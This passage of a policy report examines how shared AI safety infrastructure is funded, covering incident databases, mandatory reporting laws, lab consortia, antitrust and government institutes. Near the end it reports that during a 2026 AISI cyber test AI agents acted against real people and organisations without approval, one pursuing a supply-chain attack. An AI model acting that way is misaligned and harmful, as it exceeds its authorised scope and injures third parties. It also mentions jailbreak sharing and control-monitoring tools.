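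Language models look most useful for labelling incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified the same 10 incidents in five ways, such as by type of risk and severity of harm. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final answers at least as closely as the experts had initially agreed with each other.

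That was sometimes a low standard. The experts' agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers also refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for the final test, so the models might do worse on new ones. MIT plans a larger study.

Even so, software could do much of the labelling that people haven't had time for. Paeth and colleagues reported that two detailed labelling schemes covered only 214 and 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents in 2024. The pilot gives little evidence about the earlier steps, because the models worked on incidents that editors had already checked and merged.

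### A rough yearly budget

The workload is growing quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The figure for May to July 2026 was 148, and the database added about 210 more by mid-November. At that rate, it would add about 720 a year.

The estimate below values editors' time at $60 an hour and assumes three further reports for each new incident. The times per task are guesses.

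| Cost | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New incidents | $86,000 | 720 at two hours each |
| Further reports | $43,000 | 2,160 at 20 minutes each |
| Updating old records | $27,000 | 1,800 at 15 minutes each |
| Software | $100,000 | Half an engineer |
| Hosting | $30,000 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$286,000** | |

This is about a quarter of the estimated upkeep of the suite of agent tasks. It leaves out management and legal advice. If the number of incidents doubled, editing would cost another $129,000 a year, unless software made each record faster to produce.

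Past support has been modest by comparison. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $100,000 grant for maintaining the database, which would cover about four months of this budget. The Digital Safety Research Institute has offered labour, announcing in *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* that it would continue developing the database's code. This help could remove much of the software cost, but only while the work suits the institute's own research plans.

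### The search for sponsors

In January 2026, McGregor asked for money for the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the database held over 5,000 reports and had reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November 2025 it sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 full downloads would require, and in December the traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor wondered whether AI agents were responsible for some of this traffic.

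That seems likely, since 80,000 full copies in one month is a lot for a website that most people presumably visit to read a few pages. The database could keep ordinary reading free and charge companies that download in bulk, as the package registries have proposed. But a fee might lead users to rely on old copies, and hosting is probably a small part of the total cost anyway.

McGregor looked instead to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which help companies follow rules and manage risks. These firms use incident data in their products. Some also buy advertisements that appear when people search for the database by name, so they value its audience. McGregor offered a one-year trial partnership to a limited number of them, led by Trustible, an AI governance company.

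McGregor turned to companies because McGregor thought philanthropy was poorly suited to maintaining a project, though the post invited funders to prove this wrong. The Open Philanthropy grant is a partial counterexample, since it paid for maintenance. Epoch AI also gets most of its money from philanthropy. But a foundation can stop funding at the end of any grant, and so can a sponsor at the end of a one-year trial. Sponsors have the advantage of a continuing commercial need for the data, but they might decide the free version is good enough.

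McGregor offered sponsors "early and guaranteed access" to data and direct input into the database's development as a reason to pay. Early access does little harm if everyone else waits only a day or so, but a long delay would turn part of a public good into a club good. It could also let a sponsor warn its own clients about a danger before the people exposed to it find out.

A bigger risk is that compliance firms could steer development toward features that suit large companies, leaving less time for work such as the Kosovo search, which probably has few paying customers. These firms also benefit when AI looks dangerous, because they sell risk management, whereas a lab may want its failures to look minor. The database could publish sponsors' requests and give sponsors no say in which incidents to include or how to describe them.

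The appeal seems to have had limited success. In August, *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) named Trustible as a sponsor and again asked readers to donate. But Trustible was already leading the trial when McGregor announced it, so its sponsorship doesn't show that the appeal attracted anyone new. The January post promised a series on funding, but no second part had appeared on the AI Incident Database blog by mid-August. It is unclear how much money sponsors have provided.

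As described in the August article, Trustible's software uses the data to briefly summarize what each AI system was meant to do, then looks for similar purposes among a client's own systems. A company that uses one coding assistant can therefore learn from an incident involving another. According to the same article, the database doesn't accept paid posts, which is a sensible limit on what sponsors can buy.

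### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

More money would pay for more editors, but they would still rely mostly on public sources. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own incidents, but eight years later this has mostly not happened.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives legal liability as a main reason for the companies that best understand a failure not to write it down. Someone who sues a company for damages has to show that its product caused harm. An honest incident record describes the harm and often its cause, and the plaintiff may be able to demand a copy. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while some 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

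This is plausible, but it rests on McGregor's experience, not on a count of withheld incidents. Companies may also fear bad publicity, want to protect trade secrets, or see no benefit in spending staff time on reports. Some of the database's records come from court cases, so a law that protected companies from being sued would close off one source of reports. It would also weaken one of their reasons to prevent harm.

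McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make a company's own products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing unless the labs also shared the lessons privately.

When governments publish security flaws, as the CVE Program does, most people see this as good for companies and the public. Powerful companies have more reason to resist the publication of records of harm, because those records could help people sue them. McGregor suggests that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later.

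Starting with security incidents would leave out a lot. Atherton put only 11 of the 148 incidents from May to July in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity. The largest group, scams and impersonation, had 27. McGregor's May slides suggest a broader definition of a security incident, which includes any case where a hosted model fulfils a request it was supposed to refuse. That might bring in some of the scams. It wouldn't cover a hiring model that repeats the bias in its training data, because that can happen without anyone breaking through a safeguard.

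The slides also point out that governments use a lot of AI and have their own interest in recording its accidents. Requiring public agencies to report them would be a fairly cheap way to begin without waiting for companies to volunteer.

### What aviation offers people who report

McGregor cites aviation as a model and writes that people report failures because they know the system exists to prevent them from happening again. American pilots also have a more concrete incentive to report.

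In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction for their approach. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and NASA runs it with FAA funding.

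NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

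An AI reporting system could easily copy the arrangement in which one agency pays and another collects the reports, but the legal protection would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to impose its own penalties, but AI companies also fear lawsuits from the public, which a regulator can't waive.

Another part of aviation law comes closer to the protection labs would want. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Courts have disagreed about protecting airlines' voluntary safety reports. One federal court gave an airline's reports limited protection in a lawsuit in 1997, and another refused to do so in 2008.

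An AI law could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a shared incident report but let them obtain the underlying logs and emails. Reporting would then be less risky for companies, but they couldn't hide a fact by putting it in a report. Individual engineers might also report, as pilots do, if the law protected them from retaliation by their employers.

Confidential reporting would need its own budget. If 5,000 reports came in each year and two analysts each spent an hour on every report, the work would cost $600,000 a year at $60 an hour. That is about twice the estimated budget for the public database, and it excludes secure storage.

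### Who pays for other systems and what the public sees

Some governments now require companies to report incidents, but mostly only severe ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, finds that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU base their deadlines on severity.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", which include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The EU AI Act covers a wider set of harms, including serious violations of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days.

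| System | Who pays | What it collects | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Grants, sponsors, donors and partners who contribute work | Public reports of harm or near harm | Full records, free to download |
| OECD monitor | The OECD, funded mainly by its member governments | News about AI incidents and hazards | A searchable website |
| EU AI Act | Companies write reports; public authorities handle them | Serious incidents | No general right to see individual reports |
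| California's SB 53 | Companies write reports; the state handles them | Critical safety incidents | Reports are exempt from public records requests; the state must produce yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| H.R. 9333, proposed | Would need federal money | Would define many kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reports | Depends on the final law |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | FAA | Confidential reports of safety problems | Reports without identifying details |

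The compulsory systems can obtain facts that no journalist has, but they would miss most of what the AI Incident Database collects. A voice-cloning scam, for example, would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California. The exemption from public records requests also doesn't stop a plaintiff from asking for a company's internal documents in a lawsuit.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead collects as much news as it can. Its monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total, though the OECD's figure includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. Software processes articles from a commercial news service, which makes it easier to keep up with a growing volume of news. But like the AI Incident Database, the monitor can miss failures that companies never disclose.

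If the AI Incident Database closed, the OECD monitor would be a partial backup because it gathers its own news. MIT's tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, so it could not serve as a backup.

H.R. 9333, introduced in the US House in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting, but McGregor expects its definitions and thresholds to be hard to agree on. The executive branch has also begun work. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the Super Intelligence Force had asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents. Giving the job to a defence official may mean the government will start with security, as McGregor recommended.

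CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. This makes sense because each source misses things the others can catch. For other developers to benefit, authorities would need to share the lessons from confidential reports, with names and trade secrets removed. Someone would have to pay for that editing, which the authorities are best placed to do because they already have the details.

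## Paying through a consortium of labs

Labs can set up a consortium without legislation, and the biggest ones already have. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes advice on safe development, runs a private channel for warnings between members, and manages a small research fund. Its budget would not cover the $10 million suite in the five-lab example, but the designers of a consortium that could would face the same choices the Forum did about membership, fees and votes.

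### Who may join

Members of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build or deploy frontier models. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a lab can trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum chose a wide definition to bring in more companies that could contribute.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page in September 2024, applicants also needed published guidelines on managing risks, support for outside evaluations, and evidence that their own safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. They had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, and to promise financial support for at least three years.

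These conditions stop a careless lab from buying a good reputation, but they also mean that lab doesn't pay, because the Forum can't charge a company it won't admit. The six companies with board seats don't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Those labs may not have applied, qualified or wanted to pay. A consortium that mainly needs money could sell any lab access to its tests and reserve full membership for labs with a safety record.

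MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate chatbot test, is much broader. In late 2024 it had more than 125 members and affiliates, including chipmakers, cloud companies, start-ups and universities. Companies that sell chips or build products on other firms' models also benefit from trustworthy tests, so it makes sense to ask them to share the cost. But Olson's theory predicts more free riding in a larger group, and few people would want to send working jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to that many organisations. A broad consortium is therefore better suited to tests whose results many people need to accept than to material that has to stay secret, which is better handled by a small group.

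### How much each member pays

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If six members split the 2025 total equally, each would pay $500,000, but the report lists only totals. Programmes took 61% of spending that year and administration 35%. If the Forum spent all its revenue, programmes got about $1.8 million, which is $700,000 more than the estimated upkeep of one suite of agent tasks.

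Equal fees are simple but work badly when labs benefit unequally. In the earlier example, one lab gets $12 million of benefit from the suite and four get $2 million each. An equal fee of $2 million would leave the four smaller labs with no gain. If fees were proportional to benefit, the large lab would pay $6 million and the others $1 million each, and every lab would get more in benefit than it paid.

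Only the lab knows how much it benefits, and it has a reason to understate the amount, so a consortium needs to base its fees on something it can check. Test runs are easy to count, but charging for each one discourages testing. Revenue from AI products is probably a better basis for dividing the fixed costs, although Google and Microsoft could dispute how much of their revenue comes from AI.

Ability to pay is not the obstacle. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour, so this one member takes in the equivalent of the Forum's entire fiscal 2025 revenue in 23 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but paying for a sixth of a $10 million suite would take only 13 minutes of its revenue a year.

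### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders also paid into a separate research fund, set up in October 2023. The other donors were Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million, and the annual report as $12 million. Neither figure separates the labs' money from the philanthropic donations. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed donors.

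| Stage | Amount | Recipients | Average grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, from April 2024 | $4 million | 12 | $333,000 | Biosafety evaluations, methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and detecting deception |
| Second round, November 2025 | $5.2 million | 11 | $473,000 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content |
| Remainder | $0.8 million to $2.8 million, before running costs | Not yet known | Not yet known | Narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks |

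The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test. The second drew more than 100 proposals and funded 11, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Several of these projects will produce new benchmarks or evaluations, including one from SecureBio on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. None of the 11 titles mentions maintaining an existing resource. Titles are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the general preference for building resources over maintaining them.

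Pooling gives grantees some protection from any single donor. Apollo Research, for example, won a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. It also assesses models for OpenAI, one of the fund's donors. OpenAI would find it harder to punish Apollo through a shared fund than through a direct contract.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025, about halfway between the late-2024 call for second-round proposals and the awards, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum took over, which kept the fund going but put the labs' own association in charge of the grants. A founding agreement could avoid this by naming a second independent administrator in advance.

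At the second round's average grant size, the remaining money would pay for six more grants at most. The fund has been useful, but a one-off fund of this size can't support several test suites for years. That would take regular contributions, and the labs have announced a narrower use for the remaining money but no plan to add more.

### Who votes

Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's operating board. Of the six listed in the annual report, four work in policy or public affairs, one is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and one directs AI work at Amazon Web Services. The Forum doesn't lobby, but it sends comments to government agencies.

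This arrangement is normal for a trade association but awkward for a body that tests its members' products. Esposito and Zhang fear that the companies being tested could tilt a benchmark, and if only members sit on the board, they could do so by ordinary vote.

Weighting votes by fees would make this worse. The large lab, which pays $6 million of the $10 million, would have 60% of the votes and could decide everything alone. One vote per member avoids that, but it lets the four labs that contribute the other 40% control how the consortium spends the large lab's $6 million, and the large lab might not agree to join on those terms.

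MLCommons's founding board in 2020 included an outsider, Harvard professor Vijay Janapa Reddi, alongside representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. One academic can't outvote five companies, but can object to a decision and publicly explain why.

A stronger protection would be to let members vote on the total budget while a committee without lab employees chooses and retires the tests. Members could still cut the whole budget if they disliked the results, but it would be much harder for them to remove one inconvenient test without anyone noticing.

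### What non-members get

The Frontier Model Forum makes its advice public. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as securing AI agents and testing for biological risks in several languages. In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares to the severity scores for software flaws. A common scale would also help labs outside the Forum if different people scored the same jailbreak similarly, which has proved hard with software flaws.

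The Forum keeps its more sensitive material private. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and who might be behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control

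The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology or cybersecurity requests that could have harmless or harmful uses. These exchanges and datasets are the beginnings of a shared red-team corpus, which is a club good because access is limited to members.

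It is hard to judge how well the exchange works because the update gives neither the number of items shared nor an example of a safeguard that a lab changed as a result. A lab could satisfy the agreement by sharing jailbreaks it had already fixed and withholding the ones that still worked. The Forum could publish yearly counts, including how many warnings led another member to change something, without revealing any details.

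The Forum plans to try sharing information with labs outside its membership. This would improve safety, because attackers who find one model well defended can move to another. But a lab that receives the information free has less reason to pay the fee. The Forum could compromise by sending urgent warnings to every lab that can keep them confidential and reserving the full datasets for contributors.

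Even a well-run channel would not replace a public incident database. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned in May that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes and need separate designs. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that industry needs trusted channels for passing information to the public and policymakers. The Forum uses its website for this and shares threat intelligence through the private channel.

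### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who pool money must also comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", so good intentions are no defence. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

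The table sorts joint activities by risk, largely following Felstead's analysis.

| Activity | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for and running common tests | Low | It is joint research, and leaves members free to compete |
| Sharing jailbreaks and incident reports | Low | The information concerns safety, if members leave out business plans |
| Giving rivals access to unreleased models | Medium | Rivals might work out what a lab will release, and when |
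| Agreeing to pause if any member's model fails a test | High | A court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Agreeing on prices to pay for safety work | Very high | It is price fixing, whatever the motive |
| Agreeing to stay out of each other's markets | Very high | It divides the market |

Felstead favours a new exemption for sharing information about risks, but thinks existing law probably permits most joint safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models without an exemption.

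Under these limits, members of a consortium can agree to pay $2 million each for a test suite, but each must decide alone how to recover the money from customers. The consortium should report test scores and leave release decisions to the individual labs. If members promised to stop work whenever another member's model failed, one lab's failure would restrict another's output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs defend such a promise in court but would not remove the legal risk.

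A written contract helps reduce the antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to people who make or carry out a contract for a joint research venture. Members that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The law excludes agreements to divide markets and exchanges of price or sales data that the research doesn't need. Felstead thinks it would probably cover joint work on red-teaming methods and technical benchmarks.

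The government could remove more of the doubt. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what new ones should cover. The old guidelines would not have helped the leading labs much, because their main safe harbour applied only to groups with no more than 20% of a market. Labs can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific plan. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but the department can change its position, and states and private companies can still sue.

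The argument over antitrust became much louder in autumn 2026, but it was mostly about slowing AI development, not about labs sharing the cost of safety infrastructure. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had already questioned the labs' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

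Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a narrower proposal, a bill to protect joint work on AI security risks. Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already give labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

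Miller's view seems right for a body that only funds tests. An exemption might make lawyers more comfortable, but the labs don't need to wait for one before sharing the cost of a test suite. A lab that gives antitrust law as its reason for not contributing should be able to name the part of the agreement that worries it.

### Pledges that bind only if others sign

Each lab would prefer the others to commit first. An assurance contract addresses this by making each pledge conditional on the others. For example, each of the five labs could sign a promise to pay $2 million a year for the $10 million suite, which would take effect only if all five sign.

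If the other four labs have signed, a lab that signs pays $2 million for $4 million of benefit. If it refuses, the suite isn't built and it gets nothing. If any of the others has refused, signing costs nothing because the promise never takes effect. So signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever the other four sign.

The weakness is that any lab can block the suite. A lab that values it at less than $2 million will refuse, and one that dislikes being tested may refuse for that reason alone. Lowering the threshold solves this but brings back free riding.

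| Signatures needed | Most that each signer could pay | Refusals needed to block it | Labs that could free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0 million | 1 | None |
| 4 | $2.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | $3.33 million | 3 | 2 |

With a threshold of four, a lab's best choice depends on how many others it expects to sign. If exactly three others will sign, the suite gets built only if the lab signs too, which gains it $1.5 million. If all four others will sign, the lab gains $2 million by joining them and $4 million by staying out, so signing costs it $2 million. It should sign only if it thinks the first case is at least a third more likely than the second. Each lab therefore has a reason to look reluctant, in the hope that the others will conclude they have to sign.

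An outside funder could make signing more attractive. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that people who sign a pledge should be paid if it fails. A foundation could promise each signer $100,000 if fewer than five labs join. Even a lab that expected the plan to fail would then have a reason to sign. The foundation would pay at most $400,000, if four labs signed and one refused. A large lab may care less about the money than about being publicly responsible for the failure if it refused.

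The contract also has to define what the labs are buying. If they pledge to fund only "an evaluation suite," they can later argue that the suite isn't the one they wanted. The contract should name the initial tests, the person or committee who can change them, and a date by which the labs have to sign.

### When a member leaves

An assurance contract gets the labs to start paying but doesn't keep them paying after it expires. At renewal, each lab can again save its $2 million by leaving, and the other four would probably carry on without it.

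The labs could write a rule that renewal also needs all five signatures. But once the fifth lab has refused, the other four would be better off dropping the rule than closing the suite. The fifth lab can foresee this, so the rule may not deter it. A second lab could then leave in the same way, and the remaining three would have to cover the whole bill.

Losing the largest payer is worse than losing a smaller one. If the lab that gets $12 million of benefit leaves, the other four have to pay $10 million for a suite that is worth only $8 million to them combined, so it closes. A consortium with one dominant member therefore depends on a single funder, even if it lists several sponsors.

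Longer commitments postpone the problem. If the Forum's three-year minimum ran from the date each company joined, its four founders could leave from July 2026 and Amazon and Meta from May 2027. The *Membership* page mentions no notice period after that. A three-year pledge for the $10 million suite would cost each lab $6 million. The labs could afford that, but three years is a long commitment in an industry that changes this quickly.

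If every lab's pledge ends on the same day, the suite could lose its whole budget at once, but the labs can all recommit together under a new assurance contract. Having the pledges end in different years avoids that risk, but a lab whose pledge is ending knows that the others are locked in, which makes it safer for that lab to leave.

A notice period and a reserve would help in either case. With a year's notice, a departing lab would pay another $2 million while the others looked for a replacement. A reserve of $5 million would keep the suite running for six months, and each lab would have to contribute $1 million to it. The consortium should own the questions and software so that a departing member can't take them.

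Losing access is a real penalty if the consortium keeps adding new private tests. It matters less for information a member already has. The agreement can forbid a former member from sharing a jailbreak it learned about, but the member's engineers will still know how the jailbreak works.

### Fast to start, hard to enlarge

A consortium's main advantage is that it can start quickly. The AI Safety Fund opened in October 2023 and announced its first grants six months later. By comparison, the proposal to write the CVE Program into US law never got a vote in the full House. But the fund's second round took about a year from the call for proposals to the awards.

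Labs also bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. The Forum's biosafety group includes experts from member companies and outsiders, and its discussions contributed to papers on how to classify tests, which results to publish and when a model's abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Members know which jailbreaks work on their own models, information that a government would otherwise have to buy, discover or demand by law.

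These strengths make a consortium well suited to paying for red-team corpora and private tests, which give members something that outsiders don't get. It is much less suited to paying for an incident database, which would publicise its members' failures. It is also a poor choice as the only source of scores that customers and regulators rely on, because the companies being tested could withdraw the money however careful the committee's rules are.

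The labs may soon try something more ambitious, a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026) cites reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The three labs hoped to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the Trump administration.

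Their model is FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers and is funded largely by their fees. *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Without a similar law, the new authority could write the same kinds of rules as FINRA but couldn't make a reluctant lab join or pay.

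## Paying from government budgets

A government can pay for shared safety infrastructure without any lab's agreement, but it can also stop paying without consulting the infrastructure's users, as the US government nearly did with the CVE Program. The damage from a cutoff depends partly on how the money reaches the project.

### Four routes for public money

| Route | Example | What it secures | How it can end |
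|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's own staff | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Experienced people who can see secret information and switch quickly to a new problem | Ministers cut the budget or change the agency's job, or staff leave for better pay |
| A contract | MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program | Specified work by a deadline | The contract expires, or the government declines to extend it |
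| A research grant | AISI's Challenge Fund | New tests and methods | The project finishes, and nobody has to maintain the result |
| An upkeep fund | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | Maintenance of things people already use | The maintainers finish the agreed work, or the fund loses its own budget |

Grants are easy to start but badly suited to upkeep. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, AISI's Challenge Fund had £5 million, with a limit of £200,000 per project. This limit is about a third of the estimated $785,000 cost of building an evaluation suite. A grantee who built one anyway would need another source of funding for the second year.

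Agencies and contractors can both do upkeep, but they are hard to replace. When an agency closes, its experts leave for other jobs and the next government has to recruit again. Changing contractors can require months of training, as it did at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An upkeep fund leaves the work with the people who already know it, so a project can continue with less money if the fund closes.

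### What the UK institute's budget buys

DSIT, the science and technology department that then ran AISI, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years (DSIT, 2025). A footnote describes this funding as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

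Testing has become more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a cheap test can miss what a model can do with more computing power.

The government changed its plans in October 2026, when *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced another £120 million for AISI without specifying the period. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) later gave a figure of £500 million from the Budget, but AISI's share can't be calculated from that total because it also includes cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

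AISI's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, priority access to the UK's public AI computers, and early access to leading models. The published budget is a single line, so it doesn't separate spending on tools everyone can use from spending on tests AISI runs for the government, though the outputs are easier to separate.

| Output | Who can use it | What would happen if AISI stopped |
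|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Anyone | Others could take over the code |
| Published benchmarks | Anyone | They would go out of date |
| Published results for named models | Anyone can read them | No new ones would appear |
| Private tests and confidential findings | AISI, officials and the labs concerned | They could be lost unless another agency inherited them |

By the end of 2025, AISI's free software included Inspect, two additions to it for running agents safely and testing cyber skills, and ControlArena, for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world were using these tools. AISI had also tested more than 30 advanced models by then.

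AISI's *Blog* describes several additions in 2026. Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. Optstop runs a test only until the result is precise enough, which could save other evaluators some of the computing costs estimated earlier. AISI has also published parts of the software its researchers use.

If 15 engineers maintain all the free tools and each costs £150,000 a year, the total is £2.25 million a year, less than 4% of the £60 million budget. The headcount and the cost per engineer are guesses, but the tools probably take a small share of the budget.

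AISI needs most of this software for its own work, and publishing it costs relatively little extra. The UK therefore has the same fairly dependable reason to pay as the large lab that buys a whole suite for itself, but only for software that AISI uses. An incident database, or a benchmark that AISI has outgrown, would need separate funding.

A government tester also has to pay to contain the AI systems it tests. During a cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says that work remains. The $150,000 a year allowed earlier for storing questions securely would cover little of this kind of protection.

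### Washington and Brussels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that runs the NVD. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. For the 2024 financial year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, about an eighth of what the UK planned to spend on AISI each year.

CAISI tests American models before release under voluntary agreements and has published evaluations of Chinese ones. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills. A joint test lets two governments split the cost and catch each other's mistakes.

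The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so it isn't comparable with the number of technical staff at AISI. The office also buys in some of its expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of help assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One of the six lots was for software to test AI agents.

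| Body | Published money | Main work | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing models and advising government | Testing software, benchmarks and published results |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Testing models and developing standards | Published evaluations and guidance |
| European AI Office | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help | Enforcing the AI Act | Guidance and the code of practice for general-purpose models |

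These sums pay mostly for government testing and enforcement. If the European AI Office published its agent-testing software, others could build on it as they do on Inspect. The office is much less likely to publish what it learns from a company during an investigation. A comparison of national budgets that counts the totals as spending on shared infrastructure would therefore overstate that spending.

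### The Alignment Project

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund that combines money from government, labs and philanthropists to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total.

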